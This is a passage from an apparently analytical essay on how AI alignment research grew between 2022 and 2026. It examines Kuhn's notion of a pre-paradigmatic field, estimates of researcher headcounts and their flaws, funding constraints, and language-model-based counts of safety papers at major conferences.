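# Changes in alignment's disciplinary structure between 2022 and 2026

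## What makes a field a discipline, and where alignment stood in 2022

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and the term also refers to research on that problem. In 2022 a few nonprofits, a few teams inside AI companies, some university groups and some self-employed researchers worked on it, and they held much of their discussion on web forums. Over the next four years the field grew and took on many of the outward features of an academic discipline, including government institutes and university courses. How far it also came to work like a discipline depends on what a discipline is and which signs of one are worth following.

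### Alignment, technical AI safety and disciplinary structure

In the survey *AI Alignment*, Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023) give the usual definition, that alignment aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. But researchers use the word for different goals. The position paper *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) separates three concepts of alignment, each with its own research programme, and argues that a realistic measure can advance one while working against another. The programmes have different threat models (accounts of what could go wrong), methods and values.

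Technical AI safety is technical work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing large unintended harm. It includes alignment, and it is what most counts of "the field" measure. Its boundary is unclear. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) examines the simplest definition, which counts a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. The paper finds this definition in tension with how safety researchers and organisations describe their work. The choice of definition affects counts of the field. For example, a team that reduces diagnostic errors in medical imaging software meets the simple definition, but a census of safety organisations would probably leave it out.

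Disciplinary structure means who works in a field, who employs them, where they publish, how newcomers train, and which subfields and standards the members share. A maturity indicator is something observable, such as a paper count or a replication rate, that people take as a sign that a field is becoming a discipline.

### Kuhn's pre-paradigmatic field

A field that has not yet settled is usually called "pre-paradigmatic", a term that comes from the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Route to Normal Science*, a chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) used "paradigm" for a past achievement, such as Newton's *Opticks*, that a scientific community accepts as a model for further work. Such an achievement is impressive enough to draw researchers away from rival approaches and open-ended enough to leave them plenty to do. It suggests new puzzles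 and ways to solve them, and it sets the standard for judging solutions (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Thomas Kuhn*). A pre-paradigmatic field has no such model. Its members belong to competing schools with different methods and theories, and they spend much of their effort arguing over fundamentals.

Kuhn's best-known case is electricity. In the early eighteenth century, there were almost as many views of it as there were important experimenters. Some thought attraction was the basic effect and explained repulsion as mechanical rebound, some thought the two were equally basic, and others described electricity as a fluid that ran through conductors. This last group tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, a device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's theory won over most of the field by explaining the jar, even though it never fully accounted for the repulsion between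 two negatively charged bodies. Researchers then stopped restating their foundations and studied selected effects in far more detail.

Alignment researchers themselves described their field as lacking a settled framework. John Wentworth (2021), in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, quoted Kuhn on optics before Newton, when each writer had to build the subject anew, and wrote that the passage "very much applies to alignment research". He argued that alignment is largely a problem that hasn't happened yet, involving technology that hasn't been invented yet, so researchers lack both the answers and the right way to frame the questions. He warned newcomers that they would need to put a lot of effort into explaining their assumptions, tools and strategy, both to get paid and to get useful responses from colleagues. He also thought the lack of a settled framework was a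 good reason to join, since it left room for people to bring their own.

In *Understanding AI alignment research*, Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022) also described a "lack of unifying paradigms", but attributed it to the field's youth. The first of the annual reviews of research agendas still called the field pre-paradigmatic in 2023. If youth is the cause, time and more researchers should fix the problem. If Wentworth is right, the solution depends on having AI systems that actually show the problem, or on finding a better way to think about such systems before they exist.

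### Two kinds of indicator

Some signs of a field's maturity are organisational: the number of people and papers, the employers, the publication venues, and the courses. Others are intellectual: research agendas that last, problems that members agree are important, methods they accept, and results that someone other than the authors has checked.

Kuhn observed that in the natural sciences, specialist journals, specialist societies and a claim to a place in the curriculum usually came with a group's first paradigm. He allowed two exceptions, and both bear on alignment. First, medicine, technology and law exist chiefly to meet an outside social need, so they can organise around that need without waiting for a paradigm. Second, by the time he wrote, the trappings of specialisation had "acquired a prestige of their own", which gives a group a reason to want a journal whether or not its members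 share a paradigm.

In sociology, for example, the University of Chicago opened a department in 1892, the *American Journal of Sociology* followed in 1895, and a national society formed in 1905. Nearly sixty years later, Kuhn still thought it an open question which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm.

Alignment also serves a need that comes from outside the field, and its funders are people who worry about that need. A donor who thinks AI is dangerous can pay for fifty more researchers within a year, but cannot ensure that researchers agree on a method in that time. Growth in staff, papers and courses is therefore weak evidence of intellectual progress, though it may well contribute to that progress.

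The comparison with medicine also gives some reason to doubt that alignment needs a paradigm in Kuhn's full sense, since an applied field can do useful work while its theorists disagree. Such a field still needs methods that others can use and findings that hold up when others test them, so those two indicators matter even to readers who don't find Kuhn useful.

### Who worked on alignment in 2022

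The most detailed overview of the field from 2022 is Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland's forum post *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, which they published in August and revised until October. Larsen wrote most of it while attending SERI MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, and the whole post took about 75 hours. It covers 24 groups and approaches, which the table sorts by type.

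| Type | Groups, with approximate size in 2022 |
|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic (35 technical staff); OpenAI (30 alignment researchers, beside 100 on capabilities); DeepMind (20–25 on alignment, in a company of over 1,000); Conjecture (20); Aligned AI (2–5); Encultured (3) |
| Nonprofits | Redwood Research (12–15); Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (11); Ought (10); Center for AI Safety (7–10); Center on Long-Term Risk (5–10); Fund for Alignment Research, or FAR (9); Alignment Research Center, or ARC (3) |
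| University groups | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley (20); causal incentives group at the Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford (3); the labs of Jacob Steinhardt (9), David Krueger (7), Sam Bowman and Dylan Hadfield-Menell (no size given for the last two) |
| Small projects | Truthful AI (10); Team Shard (4–6); brain-like AGI safety (4); selection theorems (2); externalized reasoning oversight (1) |

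These figures add up to a little over 200 people, but they are rough. Larsen and Lifland put question marks against several, the units vary from full-time staff to doctoral students, and none of the groups endorsed the descriptions. The two authors also said they knew little about the academic work and had included only a few academics, so the map is a better guide to nonprofits and company teams than to universities. Many of the field's organisations were new, with at least nine of the 24 entries having begun or gone public between March 2021 and August 2022.

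The groups worked on very different things. OpenAI trained models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and planned to have AI assistants help the raters once the answers became too complex to judge. Anthropic had a team working on interpretability, the study of what a trained model computes internally, which tried to work out what individual parts of a neural network do. Redwood tried to train a language model that would never continue a story in a way that injured someone. MIRI looked for a mathematical theory of agents and goals, and ARC for a way to make a model report what it internally represents as true. Encultured was building a multiplayer video game meant to expose badly aligned systems. Adam Gleave, a board member of FAR whom Larsen and Lifland quote, saw a small range of agendas "being pursued at scale", mostly human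 feedback and interpretability, and a long tail of others pursued by individuals or teams of two or three.

Research into existential risk from AI was largely theoretical before 2014, according to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a chapter on the history of that research; the rise of deep learning then made it clearer what advanced AI might look like and led to more experiments. By 2022 the field included both kinds of work. Larsen and Lifland placed twelve groups and researchers on a scale from conceptual to applied, with MIRI, ARC and Wentworth at the conceptual end, six organisations at the applied end, and three in between.

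Larsen's comments on the groups come close to Kuhn's description of writers who address the other schools as much as nature. He thought that Anthropic's training of a helpful, honest and harmless model missed the core problems, and that its interpretability work would probably not scale to human-level systems. OpenAI's plan, in his view, dealt almost entirely with specifying the right goal and hardly at all with whether a trained system would adopt it. He liked some of the mathematical work but gave it less than a 10 per cent chance of connecting with deep learning in time. He and Lifland disagreed about how much time there was, with Larsen's median estimate putting human-level AI about ten years away and Lifland's 25 to 30. These are the opinions of two people, one of them in a training programme, and they described many of their views as tentative. But they could not describe the field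 without taking sides on what the problem was, even though they intended the map as a neutral guide.

### Who paid, and where researchers published

Companies paid for their own alignment teams, and philanthropists paid for much of the rest. The largest donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The FTX Future Fund also gave heavily from February 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it went bankrupt that November.

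Independent researchers relied on smaller grants, mainly from the Long-Term Future Fund. Wentworth, who expected to make about $90,000 in 2021, spent about a day on each application and usually had a decision within a month. He reported that, in one fund manager's view, applicants could win a grant by showing a real grasp of the problem in the application, by having a reference from someone the managers trusted, or by having visible writing online that showed the same grasp. He recommended that newcomers write online. He had not been to graduate school and thought a doctorate unnecessary. In this part of the field, forum posts served as evidence of competence, as degrees and journal articles do in an established discipline.

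Much of the research also appeared on forums. Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's writing up to mid-2022 and found 2,138 posts on the Alignment Forum, a curated web forum, and 707 papers on the preprint server arXiv. They then used a language model to compare the meaning of titles and abstracts, and grouped the articles into five clusters by similarity. Work on theory, governance and human values appeared mostly on the forum, while applied work on language models and on agents that act in an environment appeared mostly on arXiv. The largest cluster, on conceptual foundations, held 988 articles, 154 of them by a single researcher, Stuart Armstrong. Kirchner and colleagues looked at who wrote in each cluster and chose the names themselves, because the field had no generally accepted division into subfields.

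The three-to-one ratio of posts to papers is uncertain. The team had extended a list of papers from 2020 and suspected that it was missing recent ones, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers from their titles and abstracts, and it found 4,621 more in arXiv's artificial intelligence section. Many of these may belong to neighbouring fields, because when the classifier compared an alignment paper with one that alignment researchers merely cite, it scored the alignment paper higher only about three times in four. Most of the field's writing was on the forum if the additions are excluded, but on arXiv if they are included. Any paper count from these years depends on which papers are treated as alignment research.

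### The indicators and what movement would look like

The field in 2022 is the baseline for eight indicators. Several cover frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models) and safety institutes (government bodies that test such models and conduct or fund research on their risks).

| Indicator | Kind | Movement towards a discipline |
|---|---|---|
| People | Organisational | More researchers, in full-time equivalents (one person's full-time work for a year), and growth that survives the loss of a funder |
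| Papers | Organisational | More papers under a fixed definition of the field, with a larger share in peer-reviewed venues |
| Employers | Organisational | Lasting safety teams at frontier developers; safety institutes with their own staff and budgets |
| Subfields | Both | Interpretability and evaluation (testing what a model can do or tends to do) gain their own venues, and also methods that their specialists share |
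| Teaching | Organisational | Regular university courses, with syllabuses that resemble one another |
| Agenda turnover | Intellectual | A falling share of research agendas that are gone, merged or inactive from one annual review to the next |
| Agreement | Intellectual | Researchers name the same problems as important and accept the same methods for attacking them |
| Independent verification | Intellectual | Outsiders check more papers' central claims, through replication, audit or testing, and the claims hold up |

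Some of these changes have more than one possible cause. Agenda turnover could fall because researchers had found approaches worth keeping, or because a few large employers had stopped trying new ones. Agreement could spread because the evidence was good, or because most jobs were in one kind of research. Independent verification is less ambiguous, since it requires someone with no stake in a result to reproduce it.

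## How many people work in the field

No official body counts AI safety researchers, so estimates come from people who list organisations and guess how many staff each one has. The best-known series is by Stephen McAleese, whose later count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), compared with about 400 in his 2022 count. The field clearly grew, but its growth rate is much harder to estimate because the two counts cover different organisations and both miss people who do safety research elsewhere.

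### From a list of organisations to a total

In 2025 McAleese compiled a list of organisations that work on AI safety, using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, Google's AI research tool, and then visited their websites. He looked at each organisation's team page, LinkedIn and recent research, and made an "intuitive guess" at its FTEs. He also noted when it opened and, in a few cases, when it closed. He added up the FTEs of the active organisations to get the total for 2025, and used the opening and closing dates to draw a graph back to 2010 and fit a curve to it.

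McAleese's 2022 estimate was about 300 technical full-time equivalents and 100 non-technical ones, meaning people in policy, governance and advocacy. He rounded the technical figure up from a sum of 277, for which he gave a range of 99 to 558. Of the 277, 197 worked at 21 named organisations, and the other 80 were independent researchers, students and academics. The 197 is close to the total on Larsen and Lifland's map from the same year, which was a little over 200, but the two sources agree less closely on individual employers. The map listed 30 alignment researchers at OpenAI, while McAleese estimated 20.

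For 2025, McAleese counted 67 active technical organisations with 604 FTEs, and about 500 non-technical FTEs. The largest technical employers on his list were the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 FTEs and Anthropic with 40. More than half of the technical organisations had five FTEs or fewer, so the field still included many tiny projects, as it had in 2022. The 2025 count leaves out people outside the named organisations, although McAleese said he might add an allowance for them.

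### Growth rates and founding dates

Over three years, McAleese's technical estimate doubled and his non-technical estimate rose from 100 to 500. The cube root of 2 is 1.26 and the cube root of 5 is 1.71, so the technical estimate grew by 26 per cent a year and the non-technical one by 71 per cent. But he reports annual rates of 21 per cent for technical FTEs and about 30 per cent for non-technical ones.

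The reported rates come from curves fitted to reconstructed staff numbers that don't match his 2022 estimates. His 2025 model gives each organisation its 2025 size in every year since its founding. Google DeepMind therefore has 30 safety FTEs in 2010, the year the company began, and Anthropic has 40 in 2021. The total changes only when an organisation opens or closes, so the curve mostly reflects founding dates, weighted by each organisation's 2025 size.

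In the technical figures, for example, organisations active in 2022 have 386 FTEs at their present size, well above the 300 that McAleese estimated at the time. Adding 243 for organisations founded from 2023 onwards and subtracting 25 for three that closed in 2024 gives 604, which is growth of 16 per cent a year. The fitted rate is higher because the curve also covers a burst of new organisations in 2021 and 2022, when the modelled total rose from 154 to 386.

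The model's non-technical figure for 2022 is 294, nearly three times the estimate McAleese made that year, and this difference accounts for most of the gap between 71 and 30 per cent. The 30 per cent is also an odd statistic, because he fitted a straight line to the non-technical data. Such a line adds the same number of people each year, so its percentage growth falls as the total rises, and a single annual rate can only be an average.

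| What is compared | FTEs in 2022 | FTEs in 2025 | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAleese's technical estimates | 300 | 600 | 26% |
| McAleese's non-technical estimates | 100 | 500 | 71% |
| Technical organisations on the 2025 list, at their 2025 size | 386 | 604 | 16% |
| Non-technical organisations on the 2025 list, at their 2025 size | 294 | 489 | 18% |
| The 21 technical organisations on the 2022 list | 197 | 223 | 4% |

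The last row of the table tracks the same 21 organisations across both counts, and as a group they barely grew. Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, went from 4 FTEs to 30. The other 20 had a total of 193 in both years, because growth at Anthropic and a few university groups offset closures and smaller estimates elsewhere. Almost all of the increase therefore comes from organisations new to the list.

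About 143 of the 604 FTEs worked at organisations that existed by 2022 but were missing from the earlier list, such as the Stanford Center for AI Safety and the training programme MATS. Some of their staff, though probably not all, may have been among the 80 unaffiliated people in the first count. The 26 per cent rate is therefore probably too high, because the second count searched more widely, while the 16 per cent rate is probably too low, because it assumes that no organisation grew. The true rate for technical staff at safety organisations plausibly lies between the two, but the data aren't enough to narrow it further.

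McAleese's 2022 model, in which each organisation grew steadily from its founding, predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, but he counted 604. His longer list of organisations could account for the whole difference of 120, because it added 143 FTEs at older organisations that were missing from the first list. The difference therefore doesn't show that the field's growth sped up.

### Objections to the count

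Readers raised several problems with McAleese's 2025 analysis, and he accepted some of them. One reader was surprised at how few technical safety researchers he listed at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and another thought DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, not the 30 he listed. McAleese replied that he had worked from the companies' research agendas and publications, and had included teams that worked full-time on technical safety or interpretability. He agreed that he might be underestimating fast-growing companies, and that staff who spend part of their time on safety could add a good deal to the effective total.

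A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI argued more broadly that the analysis counted people at AI safety organisations, while far more people work on AI safety. He said many academics do little else but have never adopted the label. He added that the list missed many Chinese groups, including some that do use the label, and that his centre had about 18 technical FTEs, whereas McAleese had listed 10. McAleese agreed that he was using staff at safety organisations as a proxy for the size of the field.

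Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. In 2022 he had put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, and in 2025 he put it above 100. The reader argued that if each new count finds people who had already been in the field for years, the latest count must be missing people too, and the true number might be 50 to 100 per cent higher, or 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs in 2025. McAleese attributed the revisions to including more organisations and no longer modelling them as starting small. The change of model explains much of the rise in the early years, but it also introduces errors. He conceded this to a different reader, who had been around in 2015 and remembered at most 30 people where the model had about 50. However, he also keeps finding more organisations, which supports the argument that the latest count is too low.

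The non-technical count, by contrast, is probably too high. It includes all 25 FTEs that McAleese attributed to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, although a member of the centre estimated that only about a quarter of its work was relevant to the risks of transformative AI. McAleese counted 4 people there in 2022, so much of the centre's apparent growth comes from a change in who was counted. The 2025 list also includes groups with broad interests in the social effects of AI, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which were already several years old in 2022 but weren't on that year's list. Growth of 71 per cent a year in non-technical work isn't credible on this evidence, although the number of Google Scholar profiles with the tag "AI governance" did rise from 45 to more than 300 between the two counts.

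### Wider definitions and larger numbers

The effect of definitions is clearest in an estimate from early 2023 by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* on AI risk arrived at about 400 people, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. It covered only direct work on existential risk, which left out people still in training and most work on AI ethics. Within those limits, it estimated the number of technical FTEs in three ways:

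- Staff lists in AI Watch, a database of people and organisations in the field, gave 196.
- A method adapted from the researcher Gavin Leech, which adds a share of academic computer science, gave 580.
- McAleese's 2022 list, with small changes, gave 267.

The geometric mean of these technical estimates is about 312, and the same procedure gives about 107 for governance and strategy. The technical estimates differed by a factor of three, even though one author made them all for the same year using the same rules. The highest came from the method that covered university departments, where people who work on safety often have other titles.

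A revised estimate can easily be mistaken for growth. 80,000 Hours used a figure of 300 until December 2022, when it raised the figure to 400 after about two days of extra work. The organisation said the increase reflected a better estimate, not a notable change in the number of researchers. Yet its later article *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* gives the old figure of 300 alongside McAleese's 1,100 for 2025. Those two figures imply growth of 54 per cent a year, while McAleese's own totals imply 40 per cent.

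In the same article, 80,000 Hours says 1,100 may be an undercount because it covers only organisations that brand themselves as working on AI safety. 80,000 Hours estimates that "a few thousand people" work on major AI risks, though not all of them on the risk that AI systems will seek power. 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* repeats this estimate and compares it with the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of a single environmental charity, the Nature Conservancy. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, thinks the number working on misalignment alone is "thousands rather than tens of thousands". He bases this on his knowledge of the organisations, and says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates that remain unpublished. These figures are informed guesses, and none comes with a list that readers could check.

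Counting authors gives much larger totals. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics, and found 20,690 authors. Nearly half of the papers were purely about ethics. A student who helped with a single paper also counts as much as someone who has worked on safety full-time for a decade, so the total is closer to the number of people who have contributed to either field than to the number who work in one of them.

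Publications give some reason to think that the organisational counts miss many people. *Whose Safety?* (2026) found that safety papers at the conferences it covers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, while McAleese's modelled technical headcount grew about fourfold. Output per person could hardly have risen enough to explain the difference. In computer science generally, *Behind the Paper Explosion* (2026) attributes nearly all the long-run growth in papers to growth in the number of active authors. If safety research follows the same pattern, most of its new authors are at universities and companies, outside the organisations on McAleese's list. Many of them presumably write safety papers only occasionally, alongside other work, so they would add less to a count of FTEs than to a count of people.

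### Growth compared with the AI companies

One reader of McAleese's analysis compared his figure of 21 per cent annual growth in the field with growth in AI development as a whole, and concluded that the number of people working to make AI more capable was growing faster, by something like 30 to 40 per cent a year. OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in 2025, or 78 per cent a year. Anthropic and DeepMind had more than tripled in size, and the number of machine-learning papers had doubled roughly every two years, or 41 per cent a year.

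The comparison is loose because a company's headcount includes sales, legal and support staff, and part of OpenAI's growth reflects its change from a research laboratory to a business with a mass-market product. Still, if capabilities staff grew by 35 per cent a year and safety staff by 21 per cent, the ratio of safety to capabilities staff would fall by more than a quarter in three years. If safety staff grew by 26 per cent a year, it would still fall by almost a fifth. The ratio could have held steady only if the count missed a growing share of safety researchers. That is possible, because many new authors appear to work outside the listed organisations.

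### Money and qualified people in 2026

Nobody has published a comparable headcount for 2026. If technical staff at safety organisations kept growing by 16 to 26 per cent, they would have numbered 700 to 760 by the autumn, but this estimate extrapolates from unreliable growth rates. The evidence about what limits the field's growth is better.

The field has already survived the loss of one large donor, the FTX Future Fund. Organisations founded after the fund collapsed employed about 40 per cent of the technical FTEs that McAleese counted in 2025. Governments helped, since the UK's institute was the largest of these new employers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also helped, and it provides more than half of the field's philanthropic money.

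By 2026 some of the best-placed employers could afford to hire more people than they could find. Beth Barnes, who founded the testing organisation METR, told Business Insider that talent was the field's main bottleneck. She said METR could raise the funds it needed and would ideally be many times its size of 35 people, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a report on the interview by the Chinese news site 金融界. METR was offering salaries of up to $503,000. However, Barnes runs one of the best-known organisations in the field, and her experience may not apply to a new group that depends on a single grant.

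Many people apply to work in the field. Research fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, several times the number of technical staff on McAleese's list, and many accepted fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. Employers had more trouble finding experienced researchers who could work without supervision and guide junior colleagues. Because they had too few mentors, they became more selective about the juniors they took on, which also slows the supply of future mentors. More money can pay for more fellowships within months, but a fellow takes years to become a senior researcher.

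Grantmaking is also a bottleneck. Julian Hazell, a former grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated that only 30 to 60 people worldwide made grants for AI safety, and that they passed up promising opportunities for lack of time. The sums they handle could soon become much larger. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported in September 2026 that Redwood Research was funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, and that the next wave of such funding depended on two AI companies' stock-market listings. Anthropic went public that autumn. According to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*, the company has pledged 5 per cent of its shares to charity, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of theirs. How much of this will go to AI safety is unknown.

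Such gifts would ease the funding shortage but tie the field's budget more closely to the fortunes of the companies it studies. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading AI companies were to lose around 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted would have guessed somewhat more than 10 per cent. Chen suspected that two of the field's main individual donors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also heavily invested in AI. In 2022 other donors could replace much of what FTX had given, because their wealth did not depend on the cryptocurrency exchange. A fall in AI shares could hit most of the field's private donors at once.

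## How many papers are published, and on what

Papers are easier to count than people because the large AI conferences publish full lists of what they accept, but it is hard to decide which papers are about safety. Under a narrow definition, ten leading conferences accepted 34 safety papers in 2020 (0.5 per cent of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent). Under broader definitions, the totals are in the tens of thousands and growth is much slower.

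### How a language model sorts the papers

The narrow count comes from *Whose Safety?*, which Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro wrote in 2026 to find out whether safety research deals with harm to Black people. They collected the title and abstract of every main-track paper from 2020 to 2025 at four machine-learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and AAAI), three on language processing and three on AI ethics. After they dropped 54 papers without a usable abstract, 69,290 remained. They used language models to sort these in two stages, because a keyword search would have misclassified many of them. "Alignment", for example, can also mean matching up two images.

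In the first stage, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a cheap model, put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and explainability, or general machine learning. The prompt defined safety as research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. It included an instruction to choose safety or ethics in uncertain cases, because the second stage could remove a paper kept by mistake but could not recover one that had been excluded. This left 3,172 possible safety papers.

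In the second stage, another version of the model reread those papers with a prompt of about 4,100 words, which included worked examples of borderline cases. It scored whether safety was each paper's main goal, one of several equal goals or a side note. Silva and Oduro discarded the papers where safety was a side note, which left 2,182, and the model assigned each of these a main topic from a list of 19.

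To check DeepSeek's labels, the two researchers had a Google model, Gemma 4, repeat both stages on samples. The models agreed on whether to keep a paper in 98 per cent of cases. They agreed on whether safety or ethics was more than a side note in 85 per cent, but most papers pass that test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.89 for the first question and 0.46 for the second. One of the researchers then labelled the papers on which the models disagreed. On the first question she agreed with DeepSeek in only 12 of 30 cases, and in the other 18 DeepSeek had kept a paper it should have dropped. On the second question she agreed with DeepSeek in 29 of 34 cases.

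The human check covered only disagreements between the two models, so it could not catch mistakes that both models made. Both also used the same definitions. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025), a paper on text classification with language models, distinguishes errors caused by an incomplete definition from errors in applying it. Agreement between two models given the same prompt is evidence only about how they applied the definition.

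The early figures are the least reliable. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which push labels in a consistent direction, from random ones. But when a category is rare, even random errors inflate its count, because far more papers can be wrongly included than wrongly excluded. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020. If the models had wrongly included one paper in 200, they would have produced about 35 safety papers by mistake, one more than the actual count. The same error rate would explain only about 100 of the 1,282 papers in 2025. The 38-fold increase is therefore unreliable, but it is hard to doubt that the annual count rose by more than a thousand.

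### The yearly series

A separate count, posted on a web forum in 2026, covers only NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR but starts a year earlier and ends a year later. The table shows both counts, with each year's share of accepted papers in brackets.

| Year | Ten conferences, *Whose Safety?* | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, forum count |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | – | 9 (0.3%) |
| 2020 | 34 (0.5%) | 26 (0.7%) |
| 2021 | 126 for 2021 and 2022 together (0.7%) | 31 (0.7%) |
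| 2022 | see 2021 | 48 (1.0%) |
| 2023 | 160 (1.5%) | 101 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 580 (4.0%) | 370 (4.2%) |
| 2025 | 1,282 (6.4%) | 744 (6.1%) |
| 2026 | – | 999 (8.3%), ICML and ICLR only |

Silva and Oduro give no separate figure for 2022. The figure of 126 safety papers for 2021 and 2022 combined comes from subtracting the other years from their total. In the forum count, 61 per cent of the papers from those two years came from 2022. If the same split held at the ten conferences, they published about 77 safety papers in 2022, or 0.9 per cent of all their papers. On that estimate, the number of safety papers grew about 17-fold between 2022 and 2025, but their share grew only about sevenfold because the conferences more than doubled in size.

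The forum count for 2026 leaves out NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place. Even so, the 999 papers from the other two conferences exceed the 744 from all three in 2025. The share of safety papers is easier to compare across years because it is similar at all three conferences.

The two columns match closely, but they are not independent, because the forum count also used a DeepSeek model and its four classes are almost identical to those in *Whose Safety?*. The match is good evidence that the method gives stable results, but much weaker evidence that the definition is sensible.

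Both series change most sharply between 2023 and 2024. Researchers wrote the papers that conferences accepted in 2024 after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, when there were widely used chat models for them to attack, train and study. The share has risen by roughly two to two and a half percentage points a year since 2023, with no sign yet of levelling off.

### Why other counts are so much larger

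The largest totals come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research through a database of hundreds of millions of articles. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimated that researchers released about 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. ETO's newer tables, for 2019 to 2024, list 11,829 articles with an American author and put their share at 21 per cent, so the total must be roughly 56,000. The ten conferences published 2,182 safety papers over nearly the same period.

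ETO searches journals and smaller conferences as well as the leading ones, and it defines safety more broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* defines safety research as work to ensure that AI systems perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects in real-world conditions. This includes work on explainability, bias, and handling noisy or unfamiliar data. A paper on helping a self-driving car recognise pedestrians in snow would qualify. But the definition excludes research agendas and tends to exclude papers that mainly reframe a problem, as much of the conceptual alignment writing of 2022 did.

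Staff at the university's Center for Security and Emerging Technology first labelled a set of articles by hand. ETO then wrote simple labelling rules based on keywords and other clues, kept those that were right at least 74 per cent of the time, and trained a classifier on the labels they produced. Publication year was one of the clues, so if ETO kept a rule based on it, some of the growth it reports would come from its method. ETO says that the classifier sometimes produces false positives and that its figures are estimates.

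The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a third definition. It searches by keyword for papers on "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness and transparency as well as safety. The number of these papers at six conferences rose from 696 in 2022 to 1,521 in 2025. Security and safety was the largest topic in 2025, with 641 papers, up from 521 in 2024.

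Searching by keyword alone turns up many irrelevant papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller searched 102,329 conference papers and found that 11,831 matched at least one of their safety or ethics keywords. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts of those papers, which eliminated 46 per cent of them.

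Even two counts that use language models can disagree about which papers are safety papers. Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of Roytburg and Miller's papers to their own data. They agreed on 81 per cent of the papers that the earlier study called ethics. Of those it called safety, they had classed only 27 per cent as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning. Roytburg and Miller's definition of safety includes robustness and explainability for all kinds of AI system, while Silva and Oduro wanted to separate work on highly capable systems from ordinary improvements in reliability. Both definitions are defensible, and the choice between them changes the label on most of the papers that the earlier study called safety.

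### Whether the growth survives a change of definition

The number of papers has risen under every definition. Under ETO's broad definition, annual output roughly quadrupled between 2018 and 2023, growing 312 per cent. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (2026) used language models to group AI papers from 2020 to 2025 into topics by similarity of meaning. Of these topics, safety and robustness had the steepest growth in both papers and citations.

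The evidence for growth in share is weaker. Stanford HAI finds that responsible AI has stayed near 8 per cent of papers at the general conferences since 2019. ETO puts safety at about 2 per cent of all AI research, both in *The state of global AI research*, which covers 2017 to 2022, and in its analysis of 2018 to 2023. But these figures are averages over six-year periods that overlap by five years, so they could not have differed much. ETO also reports that safety research grew much faster than AI research as a whole, so its share must have risen within each period, even if it remained small.

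Stanford's flat line is harder to reconcile with the rise in *Whose Safety?*. A rule that Silva and Oduro gave their models may explain part of the difference. A paper on adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to fool a system, counts as reliability if it concerns an image classifier and as safety if it concerns a language model. A researcher who attacked image classifiers in 2020 and chatbots in 2025 would have moved into the safety class without changing specialism. Explainability is divided similarly, with methods for explaining narrow models counted as reliability. Yearly figures for the reliability class would show how much of the increase comes from such moves.

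Reclassification can't explain all of the growth. When a language model sorted the papers, the wider category of safety and ethics also grew, from 5 per cent of papers at the ten conferences in 2020 to 12 per cent in 2025. Stanford's keyword list may miss papers that use newer vocabulary, which would make its share too low. Most likely, narrow safety research grew much faster than AI research in general, but by less than the thirteenfold rise in share suggests, and some of the new work came from people who had previously studied the reliability of other systems.

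### What the papers are about

In *Whose Safety?*, three topics account for 72 per cent of safety papers. Interpretability makes up 34.9 per cent, red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave) 19.3 per cent, and alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) 18.2 per cent. The forum count uses a similar list of topics.

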